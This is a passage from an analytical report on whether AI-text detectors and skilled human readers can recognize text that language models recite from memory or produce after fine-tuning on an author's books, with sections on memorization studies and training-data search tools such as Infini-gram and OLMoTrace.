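Falcon-7B-Instruct gave the tokens in the *Harry Potter* excerpt an average probability of only about 7%, and Binoculars rated the excerpt human with a score of 0.97. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet has output nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book. If a chatbot recited the excerpt word for word, the Falcon models would give the copy the same score, and it would pass as human.

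A larger scoring model would change which mistake the detector makes. A detector using Llama 3.1 70B, which has memorized almost all of that first book, would probably catch a chatbot that recites a page of it, but it would also flag a fan who quotes the same page.

Short quotations can pass as human writing even when the scoring model has memorized the source. A model can't predict a famous line until the preceding words identify it, and those first words make up a large part of a short text. This may be why the Oscar Wilde quotation had the second-highest perplexity of the 11 texts, although Hans and colleagues expected famous quotations to have low perplexity.

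Small changes to a memorized passage can also make Binoculars give the wrong result. In the example with two possible tokens, an exact copy of 100 tokens scores 0.18 if the models give each correct token a 99% probability. Replacing one token with the less likely alternative raises the score to 1.00, the average for human text. The perplexity rises only from 1.01 to 1.06, so a plain perplexity threshold would still flag the passage. A model sampling with these probabilities would make about one such change per 100 tokens.

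Real models are rarely this certain about a whole passage. They may also become less certain after an unexpected word, which would raise the cross-perplexity and lower the score again. Still, many of the copies researchers extract from models are near-verbatim. Different wording or line breaks in the test copy might also explain why "Blowin' in the Wind" passed despite its low perplexity.

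## How trained classifiers treat copied human writing

Unlike a likelihood-based detector, a trained classifier compares a text with the human and AI examples from its training. It should therefore label a passage written by a person as human, even when a model reproduces it. Most of the available tests support this, but in one report a classifier flagged almost half of *Moby-Dick* as AI-written.

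### Training on matched pairs

Most of these tests used Pangram's classifier. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, describe the original training method. They started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, including books, reviews, news articles and Wikipedia pages, and set aside 4 million of them for testing. Then they did the following:

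1. They took a sample of the human documents and had language models write a "synthetic mirror" of each one, a new text on the same topic and of about the same length. For a review, the prompt gave the name of the business, the star rating and the length.
2. They trained a neural network to tell the originals from the mirrors.
3. They ran the network on the larger pool of human documents and collected ones that it wrongly flagged.
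4. They added those documents and new mirrors of them to the training set, trained the network again, and repeated the process until it stopped improving.

The two texts in a pair match in topic and length, so the network has to distinguish them mostly by wording. The extra rounds of training reduced false positives on the reserved documents from 2.29% to 0.02% overall, and from 0.85% to 0.01% for books. They also help the network avoid the errors that likelihood-based detectors make on famous texts. If the network flags the Declaration of Independence, the developers can add it to the training set with the label "human".

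Newer versions of Pangram are language models that the company fine-tunes for this task. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about 1 in 24,000, and a false negative rate of 0.34%, or about 1 in 300. Ronacher (2026) explains in *Interpreting Pangram* that the company still pairs known human writing with new AI text on the same topic. It now also has language models edit parts of the human texts so the classifier can learn to recognize mixed authorship.

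The technical report also gives an AUROC of 0.9916, which is too low to match the two error rates. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI text while flagging 0.0041% of human text must have an AUROC of at least 0.996 on the same data, so the figures must come from different test sets or different rules for flagging text.

Error rates also depend on what people submit. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that an open Pangram model, separate from the commercial product, flagged 4.5% of English control pages at a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text. Some of those pages may have contained machine-written text, which would make the error rate look higher than it is.

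### Why a copied passage should pass

If a training set contains equal numbers of human texts and mirrors, the ideal classifier gives a text x the score

score(x) = P_mirror(x) / (P_mirror(x) + P_human(x))

where P_mirror(x) is the probability that a mirror is x, and P_human(x) is the probability that a human document in the training set is x. A score near 1 means AI and a score near 0 means human. Mirrors are newly composed reviews, essays and stories, so they almost never contain a page of Melville. P_mirror is therefore close to zero for such a page, and so is the score.

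This score is based on the likelihood ratio discussed earlier, but it depends on how often models recite a passage when asked to write mirrors, not on how often they recite it for ordinary users. Suppose chatbots started to output a certain poem a thousand times as often as people quote it. The poem would be strong evidence of AI output, but the classifier would keep labeling it human until its developers retrained it on examples that included the poem.

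Research on the classifier's internal workings also suggests that it relies on the habits of particular models. *Seeing in Pangram Space* (Masrour, Thai and Emi, 2026) recorded the activations inside Pangram 3.3.2 as it processed AI texts. A simple statistical model could identify which of six model families, such as Claude or Llama, had produced a text from these activations alone, with up to 91% accuracy. The developers had never given the classifier that information. When a model recites a memorized page, the text has the human author's habits of wording instead of the model's.

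No published study seems to have run a commercial detector on passages that a model recited from memory, so the claim that they pass as human is an inference. For exact copies the inference is small, because a detector gives a copy the same verdict as the original if both are submitted in the same way. Its results on human writing therefore also apply to exact copies of that writing. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 3.3*, the model card for an earlier version of the Pangram detector, that it flagged 0.01% of 10,495 pieces of long creative writing. If a chatbot recited all of those pieces word for word, that version would flag about one copy.

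The classifier is more likely to flag some kinds of memorized text than others. According to the same model card, the false positive rate is 0.49% for poetry, about 50 times the rate for long creative writing, and false positives are also more likely on templated writing, instructions and reference sections. The classifier may therefore flag some of the boilerplate that Barmina and colleagues' models recited. Speeches seem less likely to be flagged. Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 1,058 in its test, while Binoculars flagged Martin Luther King's.

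The training method could also cause errors on famous texts. Emi and Spero sometimes gave a model the opening sentences of a human document and asked it to write the rest, which is how researchers extract memorized passages. If the model recited the original, the training set would contain the same passage twice, labeled once as human and once as AI. A few such pairs would barely affect the average error rate, but they would involve the passages that models have memorized best.

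Near-verbatim copies are harder to predict, since they resemble human writing that a model has lightly edited. According to company figures in eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review*, Pangram 4 labels as fully AI only 0.01% of human writing polished with a tool such as Grammarly, compared with 0.18% for the previous generation. A memorized page reproduced with a few changed words would probably pass too, or at worst get a label such as "lightly AI-assisted".

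### Stories made of human paragraphs

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Pham, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Frankentext*. They gave five models 1,500 random paragraphs from the Books3 collection and asked for stories of about 500 words, using 100 prompts from a Reddit writing forum. The models had to copy 90% of each story word for word from the paragraphs and write only the connecting text. They then edited their drafts to make them more coherent. None of the models reached 90%, but Pangram passed more stories from the models that copied more:

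| Model | Average share copied | Stories that Pangram rated human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42% | 23% |
| Qwen3 32B | 36% | 7% |

When the same models wrote stories in the usual way, Pangram rated none of the stories as human. The five models differ in other ways besides how much they copied, but the pattern also held for Gemini alone. When the researchers asked Gemini to copy less, Pangram flagged more of its stories as AI-written.

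Giving a model human prose made little difference to the classifier's rating if the model did not copy it. In another test, Gemini received 1,500 paragraphs related to each prompt, with no instruction to copy them. It copied less than 1% of the text, and Pangram rated only 2% of the stories human.

The paragraphs came from the prompt, not the models' memory, but that should not affect a classifier's result. The researchers used Pangram to pick out drafts for rewriting, which could have inflated the results. They did this in only 6 of 100 Gemini runs, so it could account for at most six percentage points of Gemini's 59%. The stories also jump between unrelated books, unlike a recited chapter, and it is unclear how this affected the scores.

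### What the classifier remembers

So far, "memorized" has meant that a language model can reproduce a text, but a classifier can also memorize texts from its own training. If Pangram passed old books only because its training data labeled them "human", its low false positive rate on them would be little evidence of how it treats unfamiliar writing. The blog post *Scanning for Pangram errors* describes the worst case, a classifier that passes every text it has memorized and flags everything else.

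To test for this, the blogger, who runs a community for romance readers, bought old books that had no ebook on Amazon and no copy on archive.org. The blogger cut off the spines, scanned the pages, converted the images to text and submitted 45 whole books to Pangram in July 2026. The books contained 2,883,616 words, which Pangram divided into 8,029 segments. It labeled one segment "AI" and three "AI assisted".

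All four contained text that was not in the books. The conversion software, itself an AI model, had invented tables on blank pages, including one in Chinese in a novel called *Double Duty Nurse*. Pangram therefore had no known false positives. If the segments were independent, a false positive rate above about 1 in 2,700 is unlikely for books of this kind. The test is too small to confirm the company's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000.

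Other tests on unfamiliar writing had similar results. In *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, Whitcomb (2026) describes submitting two unpublished novels to Pangram, each about 35,000 words long and written years before ChatGPT. Pangram flagged nothing. Whitcomb also describes another blogger's test of 150 articles that the *Pan African Review* published before 2024. Pangram flagged none of them, and its chief executive said the company had not trained on them.

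These results suggest that a recited passage can pass as human writing even if the classifier has never seen it. But language models are unlikely to have trained on the scanned books or the unpublished novels either, so these tests can't show whether a language model's memory of a text affects the classifier's verdict. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a more relevant test, on a sample of 10,000 web pages from April 2019. The pages come from C4, a collection that researchers built for training language models, so many models have probably trained on them. Pangram 4 flagged none of the pages as AI-written. But most ordinary web pages are not repeated often enough for a model to memorize them, so this result is little evidence of how the classifier treats famous books.

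### The report about *Moby-Dick*

Pangram gave a very different result for *Moby-Dick*, attributing 44% of the famous novel to AI. *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the test, which was part of a client's project. The whole novel was too long for one scan, so Brinsa scanned it in blocks and added up the results.

Chance can't explain this. *Moby-Dick* has roughly 210,000 words, or nearly 600 segments of the average length in the scanning test. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of even one false flag would be only about 6%.

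Brinsa's client suspected that training on books had confused the detector. Brinsa replied that human books in the training data should instead help the classifier recognize human writing. Pangram's training sources include Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books, so Melville's novel could have been one of the human examples.

Another possible explanation is that language models had memorized the novel. If they recited *Moby-Dick* when they were supposed to write mirrors of it, the classifier would have been trained on some of Melville's sentences labeled "AI". This would also fit the clean results for the 45 forgotten books, which no model could recite. But this is speculation, and memorization can't explain a second result in Brinsa's article. Brinsa wrote a new, unpublished passage, using only Grammarly to correct typos and punctuation, and Pangram rated it 100% AI.

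The version of Pangram also matters, and the report's publication date doesn't show which one Brinsa used. Brinsa published the report on September 1, 2026, about a month after Pangram 4 came out, but The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* notes that version 3 stayed available until September 30. Brinsa acknowledges that the size of the blocks could also have affected the total.

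The 44% figure is hard to reconcile with the other tests, and one set of scans is not enough to overturn them. A better test would submit *Moby-Dick* and several forgotten novels from the 1850s to the same version of Pangram, in blocks of the same length. If Pangram flagged only *Moby-Dick*, Melville's fame would be a more convincing explanation than his style.

### Imitation without copying

AI text can also pass as human when the model composes every sentence. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages were written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. For each author, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by that author and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a topic the model chose. Each model then wrote another piece on the same topic from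 a short, plain prompt.

The detectors caught nearly all the pieces from plain prompts, missing at most 2 of 297. They missed far more of the imitations:

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Imitations missed | Fiction only | Scientific prose only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 11% | 2% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 18% | 5% | 29% |

Pangram did worst on scientific prose by Gemini, where it missed 16 of 33 passages. Scientific writing follows strict conventions, which may leave fewer differences between a scientist's wording and a model's. Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss, because a model had written the whole passage. Counting those verdicts as detections would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10% to 6%.

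The difference between copying and imitation is clearest in fiction. Pangram missed only 1 of 99 imitated pieces of fiction, but it judged more than half of the stories that Gemini and GPT-5 assembled from human paragraphs to be human. The two studies used different models and versions of Pangram, but the gap is large enough to suggest that copied human wording is much harder to detect than imitated human style. Developers can also fine-tune a model on an author's books, which gives it far more to learn from than five passages. Classifiers often judge text from models without instruction tuning to be human, even when it is new, probably because the AI text used to train the classifiers comes mostly from chat assistants.

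Text that a classifier labels "human" could be a person's own work, a passage a model recited or a good imitation, so the label is not evidence that a model copied something.

### Scoring mixed documents

Pangram divides long documents into segments and scores each one. In version 3.3, a score of up to 0.25 means human, and a score of 0.75 or more means AI. Scores in between mean light or moderate AI assistance. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) explains that the main result is the percentage of the text that Pangram attributes to AI, and that the classifier's confidence appears separately. Many people mistake the percentage for the confidence.

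In July 2026 someone accused deBoer of using AI in an old essay because Pangram had rated a section of about 300 words as 100% AI, with high confidence. deBoer, who says he never uses language models to write or edit, then submitted the entire essay, which is about 5,000 words long. Pangram rated it 100% human, again with high confidence. If Pangram had still attributed the section to AI, the essay should have scored about 6% AI. When deBoer broke the section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those human too.

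This is probably because the classifier judges each segment as a whole. On its own, the section was probably a single segment. In the full essay, its sentences could have shared segments with the surrounding paragraphs, which would change the evidence in each segment. deBoer found that he could get AI text to pass as 100% human by surrounding it with human text, and human text to come out as 100% AI by surrounding it with AI text.

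Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4, released about ten days after deBoer's post, is better at finding the boundaries between human and AI text. Pangram's rating of a passage still seems to depend on the surrounding text, however. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test of Pangram 4.1 on a French journal's article that openly quoted long passages from ChatGPT. Pangram rated the document 93% human, and it rated some segments containing passages credited to ChatGPT as human with high confidence. In other trials, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed.

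A classifier also judges a recited passage together with the text around it. Most copying in ordinary chatbot answers is too short to make much difference. A 100-character match is about 18 words, or 5% of the average segment in the scanning test, which was 359 words long. A recited page could fill a whole segment, and Pangram would then probably rate that part human and the rest of the answer AI. If the page were split across two segments, each would mix copied and composed text, and the result would be harder to predict. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, Claude's stories were about half copied, and Pangram rated about half of them human.

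## Human readers and models fine-tuned on an author's books

Some people can spot AI writing as reliably as the best trained classifiers. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often use AI to write judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. These readers judged the wording, as classifiers do, so a passage that a model copies from a person should also seem human to them, unless they recognize it.

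AI text can also lose its usual signs when someone fine-tunes a model (trains it further) on one author's books. Classifiers rarely flag the result, and many readers prefer it to imitations by trained writers. But fine-tuning can cause a model to output long memorized passages, so it isn't obvious whether such text is new writing in the author's style or partly the author's own words.

### What skilled readers notice

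Half the articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For the other half, the researchers gave a model the title and subtitle of each human article and asked for a new one of about the same length. The readers worked through five batches of 60 articles, explained each verdict in a paragraph and received no feedback. The AI articles in the first two batches came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The third batch used paraphrased GPT-4o text, and the fourth used OpenAI's o1-pro. For the last batch, the researchers told o1-pro to avoid the clues the readers had described.

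The readers' majority verdict was right on all 150 human articles and wrong on only one AI article, which was by o1-pro. It was right on every article in the last batch, where Binoculars caught at most 6.7% of the AI articles. The better of two Pangram versions matched the readers by catching 99.3% of all the AI articles, but it wrongly flagged 2.7% of the human ones.

Frequent use of AI doesn't guarantee this skill. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader among their first five recruits, then tested ten more people with a similar background. All ten often used AI and had worked as writers or editors, but only four qualified. The other four original recruits, who didn't use AI for writing, did little better than guessing. They caught 57% of the AI articles in the first batch and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5.

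The near-perfect result depends on combining five opinions, since even the selected readers could fail individually. One caught only 5 of the 30 articles by o1-pro and none of the 30 in the last batch, because this reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human author.

The researchers sorted the readers' explanations by the clues they mentioned. These were the most common, with the last column inferring what a reader would find in prose that a model had copied from a person:

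| Clue | Share of explanations | Sign of AI | In copied human prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial" | The author's own vocabulary |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only … but also" and lists of three | The author's own patterns, which may include these |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | No mistakes | Few mistakes, if an editor corrected the original |
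| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing without humor | The author's own ideas and jokes |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike | The original quotations |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation | The author's own level of detail |

None of these clues would reliably expose a copy of human text. Correct grammar is the clue most likely to give one away, but the human articles in the study were also professionally edited, and the majority vote didn't flag any of them. If a model had recited those 150 articles word for word, every copy would have been judged human by the same votes. With a sample of 150, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%.

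When the readers judged o1-pro's articles, they also paid more attention to signs of human writing. For example, they noticed that journalists repeat the word "says", while models prefer verbs such as "notes" and "explains". If a model recited a news article from memory, the text would contain the journalist's "says", which would make these readers more likely to judge it human.

Some copied human prose would look like AI writing. When the skilled readers wrongly flagged a human article as AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve". Lincoln's "of the people, by the people, for the people" could also look suspicious because it is a list of three. Inexperienced readers might flag even more copied prose, since those in the study treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI, and both are common in older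 books and encyclopedias.

People can also use clues beyond the wording. A teacher may recognize a famous page, or notice that an essay on a recent election suddenly turns into Victorian prose. A teacher who recognizes the page knows who wrote it, but not whether a chatbot output it.

Russell and colleagues tested their experts mainly on nonfiction. In a small pilot with stories from Reddit, the inexperienced readers identified 62.5% of the AI stories, but they relied partly on superficial differences, such as the human writers' use of capital letters and abbreviations. The pilot is therefore weak evidence of how well people could identify AI text that imitates an edited novel.

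### Readers' preferences before and after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI and human imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. The human imitators were 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. They wrote passages of up to 450 words, working from a description of a scene in one of the author's books, 20 sample passages and notes on the author's style.

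The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage the model would later imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. For each pair, readers chose either the better-written passage or the one closer in style to the author's original.

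The researchers report the results as odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means that readers preferred the AI passages, and a ratio below 1 means that they preferred the human ones. The percentages show how often readers chose the AI passage, with the figures for prompted models averaged over the three models:

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned models: odds ratio | AI chosen |
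|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio of 8.16 does not mean that the trained writers chose the AI passage eight times as often. They chose it in 200 of 270 comparisons, so the odds in its favor were 200 to 70, or about 2.86. The odds of choosing the human passage were the reverse, 70 to 200, or 0.35. Dividing 2.86 by 0.35 gives 8.16. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI passage won, then

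odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The squaring exaggerates the preference, but the reversal is still large. The trained writers chose the AI passage for style less than a third of the time before the models were fine-tuned and nearly three-quarters of the time afterwards.

Across both groups of readers combined, the fine-tuned model won more than half of the style comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors. The exception was Tony Tulathimutte, whose model won only 18%. The amount of text used for fine-tuning had no clear relationship with the results across all 30 authors, though Tulathimutte had published just two books.

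The fine-tuned models had one advantage over the human imitators, because they had trained on nearly everything an author had published, while the imitators had 20 sample passages and whatever they already knew. The general readers had very different tastes and agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

### What happened to the detectors

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the passages through two AI-text detectors, Pangram and GPTZero. Pangram flagged 97% of the 150 passages from prompted models and 3% of those from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the passages from prompted models and none from fine-tuned models. Pangram flagged none of the 150 human passages.

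The test included only 30 passages from fine-tuned models, one for each author, so 3% means that Pangram flagged a single passage. With so few passages, the true rate could be as high as about 17%, but that is still far below 97%, so chance can't explain the fall. These results predate Pangram 4, and newer versions may do better.

An ordinary copy of GPT-4o also corrected the grammar, spelling and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned models' passages before they were tested. This light editing didn't make the passages recognizable to either detector.

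The researchers attribute the change partly to clichés. In one passage, GPT-4o without fine-tuning compared the weeks after a man comes out as gay to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle", and two of the three trained writers who judged the passage criticized the simile. The trained writers tended to prefer passages with lower Pangram scores, and before fine-tuning, the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that relationship. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

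Nobody asked these readers to identify the AI passages. Someone can recognize machine writing and still prefer it, so the results don't show that fine-tuned models would fool the five readers in Russell and colleagues' study. However, Chakrabarty and colleagues cite reporting in The New Yorker that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing. In a direct test, experienced AI users would try to tell a fine-tuned model's passages from human ones.

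### Fine-tuning can release memorized books

The fine-tuned models had learned to turn descriptions of scenes into an author's prose. A later study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026), found that training on nearly the same task can make models reproduce books from memory. Chakrabarty and Ginsburg worked on both studies.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand plot summaries into complete passages. They then gave the models summaries of passages from other copyrighted books, which they had left out of the fine-tuning data. Most earlier extraction studies had included some of a book's text in the prompt, but these prompts contained only a summary.

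To measure copying, the researchers collected 100 outputs for each passage. They looked for runs of at least five words that also appeared in the book, ignoring phrases that the model could have taken from the summary. The coverage score is the share of the book's words that fell within these runs.

This score combines thousands of outputs, so 85% coverage doesn't mean that a model recited 85% of a book in one output. Five-word matches can also happen by chance, especially over 100 attempts. As a baseline, GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.36% coverage across 81 books, and its longest copied run was 26 words. After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85 to 90% for some books, and the longest single run exceeded 460 words, which is too long to be a chance match.

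The choice of fine-tuning texts mattered in an unexpected way:

| Fine-tuning texts | Books tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o only) | 81 books by 47 authors | 7.36% coverage on average |
| Other books by the same author | 30 books by 15 authors | Up to about 60% coverage |
| Books by Haruki Murakami | 51 books by 32 other authors | Over 80% coverage for some books |
| Novels by Virginia Woolf | *The Handmaid's Tale* | About as much copying as after Murakami |
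| Machine-written stories | *The Handmaid's Tale* | Slightly more coverage than without fine-tuning, but almost no long runs |

A model fine-tuned only on Murakami's books could reproduce long stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me*. It can't have learned Coates's sentences from Murakami, so it must have memorized them during its original training. Five randomly chosen pairs of authors gave similar results, so the effect isn't specific to Murakami.

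Coverage was highest for books by authors other than the one used for fine-tuning, probably because those books included bestsellers such as *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Books with more Goodreads ratings tended to have higher coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.70. This fits the earlier evidence that models memorize the texts that appear most often in their training data.

Liu and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning brings out text the models had already memorized instead of teaching them new content. They attribute the difference between Woolf and the machine-written stories to the original training data, which almost certainly included Woolf's novels but not the stories. But the comparison covers only one test book, and the stories also differ from Woolf's novels in style. Fine-tuning on a human novel too recent for the original training data would help show whether the training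 data or the style explains the difference.

Barmina and colleagues didn't test requests for text in the style of a named author, but the baseline provides some evidence about them. Liu and colleagues' prompts named the author and summarized a real passage, yet GPT-4o without fine-tuning never copied more than 26 words in a row. For that model at least, asking for an author's style released little memorized text before fine-tuning, though the same kind of request could release pages of it afterward.

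### Style or recall

The passages from fine-tuned models in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study may have escaped detection because they were partly copied. If a model composed a passage in Atwood's style, a verdict of "human" is wrong about who composed it, but the verdict is right if the model reproduced Atwood's own words from memory.

The researchers checked for copying and reported in the main text that no output repeated verbatim expressions from the training data, with ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. For two 400-word passages, a score of 0.2 means a shared sequence of about 80 words. Common words such as "the" and "she" can supply many of these, so a score this low rules out a copy of the whole passage.

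The researchers say the scores show little overlap with the "original author-written excerpts", apparently the passages the models were supposed to imitate. In a separate check against the same passages, described in the supplement, the researchers regenerated any output that repeated snippets of the original and checked the new one by hand. Neither comparison would reveal copying from the author's other writing.

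GPT-4o could have memorized the original passage before fine-tuning, so leaving it out of the fine-tuning data was not enough to prevent copying. Fourteen of the 15 authors in Liu and colleagues' same-author tests are among the 30 in this study, and GPT-4o was one of the models that reproduced their books.

The more serious problem is that models often reproduce a different passage from the one in the prompt. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, 39.9% of GPT-4o's copied runs longer than 20 words came from a different passage, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. One passage in Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different prompts. The reproduced passages tended to resemble the prompt in subject, and were 4.4 times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be among the 10% of the book most similar to the prompt.

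A comparison with the requested passage would miss all of these runs, so replacing outputs that copied that passage removes the most obvious cases but leaves any copying from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn that people who fine-tune models to imitate an author may unknowingly publish that author's existing sentences, and they cite the earlier study as an example of such fine-tuning.

### The comparison with each author's complete works

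A broader check in Chakrabarty and colleagues' supplement compares each output with everything the author had written. The share of overlapping words ranges from zero for five authors to 10.2% for Kazuo Ishiguro. The overlapping phrases are short, averaging about six words.

Some of this overlap came from the instructions. For a passage from Colson Whitehead's *The Underground Railroad*, the fine-tuned model called America "the grandest delusion of them all" and mentioned "murder, theft, and cruelty". One of the human imitators used both phrases too, so the scene description they were given probably contained them or something close. The output imitating Whitehead had one of the largest overlaps in the study, at 30 words.

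But the check also seems to have missed some copying. The supplement includes the fine-tuned model's imitation of a Junot Díaz story in which a woman discovers that her fiancé has cheated on her with fifty women. In it, the model writes that "fukú", a curse, "doesn't always strike like thunder". This line comes from a different book, Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. The original, as quoted in a review in the science fiction magazine Strange Horizons, has "lightning" instead of "thunder". Both versions continue with the same 12 words, beginning "Sometimes it works patiently".

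The line shares 17 words with the novel, but the supplement lists only ten overlapping words for the entire Díaz output. The researchers may have counted matches in a way that missed part of the line. One of the trained writers listed "fukú" among the phrases that made the passage sound like Díaz, so some of what this reader credited to style was copied nearly verbatim.

The check also covered only text by the author being imitated. Since fine-tuning on Murakami's books can lead a model to reproduce memorized text by more than 30 other authors, an output in the style of Díaz could contain sentences by someone else. There is no evidence that this happened in the 30 passages, but the published comparisons couldn't have revealed it.

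Even so, copying is probably not the main reason the detectors failed. In the experiment by Pham and colleagues described earlier, Pangram rated fewer than a quarter of the stories human when models had copied around 40% of the text. The largest overlap here is about 10%, but Pangram passed 29 of the 30 passages. If the supplement undercounted every output by as much as it undercounted the Díaz output, the largest overlap would still be below 20%.

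The passages' content also limits how much of them could have come from other books. They follow detailed descriptions of particular scenes, with the right characters, places and events. A model could insert a sentence from another novel, but it couldn't assemble a whole scene about Whitehead's Valentine Farm from long passages of unrelated books.

Most of the wording was therefore probably new, and fine-tuning had removed the patterns that Pangram detects. The copied fragments may have helped some passages pass as human writing. They may have influenced readers more than detectors, since one distinctive line can make a whole passage sound authentic.

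A better search could settle how much the models copied. It would compare each of the 30 outputs with the author's complete works and a large collection of other books, allowing for small changes such as "thunder" for "lightning". Running the same search on the human imitations would show how much overlap comes from stock phrases and the scene descriptions. If the models' outputs had little more overlap than the human imitations did, recall could not explain the detectors' failure.

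To test whether models must copy text to pass a detector, researchers could ask the fine-tuned models for scenes that appear in no existing book. They would search the outputs for copied lines in the same way, then run Pangram on the outputs that had none. A detection rate near 3% would mean that style alone is enough. If the rate rose towards 97%, memorized text would matter much more than the current evidence suggests.

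## Searching for the source in archives and logs

Archives and logs can provide evidence of a text's source that its wording cannot. An archive may contain an earlier copy with an author's name and a date, and a provider's log may show that a model has generated the same words before.

### Matching against known writing

Plagiarism checkers compare a document with a collection of sources, such as web pages, publications and earlier student papers, and show the passages that match. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) notes that some checkers also allow for changed or reordered words, and some try to match paraphrases. If a chatbot recites a page of a novel that is in the collection, a checker should find the page, and it can name the source, which a detector can't do. But the match looks the same whether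 a student copied the page from the book or from the chatbot.

Searching the training data of a language model takes a different kind of software, because the data can run to trillions of tokens. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built a search engine for 5 trillion tokens using a suffix array, which lists every position in a text in alphabetical order of the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the six entries are:

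1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the list. "To be" begins the last two entries, so it occurs twice. The software finds the copies by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 43 halvings for 5 trillion entries. Infini-gram counts the occurrences of a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or 35 terabytes for 5 trillion tokens.

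*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compressed the index to 44% of the size of the text, but searches became slower. Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. Common Crawl, the public web archive from which developers take much of their training data, holds about 1,000 terabytes, and they estimate that indexing all of it would take 1,200 machine-days. Even the larger searchable archives therefore cover a small part of the web, and most books were never on the web.

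OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the complete training data of the institute's OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B, that means 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

1. The software finds every stretch of the model's answer that appears word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A stretch can't continue past a full stop or a line break.
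2. It keeps the stretches that are least likely to match by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together how common each token is in the training data, so long stretches with rare words rank first. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in their test, keeps 23 stretches.
3. For each stretch, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and excerpts that come from the same document.
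5. It ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. Matches end at full stops, so the sign of a recited page would be many separate sentences that lead to the same document. A single match is much weaker evidence of recitation. When an OLMo model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included "I'm going on an adventure", the tool found the phrase in a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. The developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the model's output.

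OLMoTrace requires access to the full training data, which most companies keep secret, and it finds only exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code whose variables had been renamed. OLMoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a renamed variable. In snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names split the code into short pieces that many documents share, and the true source no longer ranked first.

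### Recited passages that a search missed

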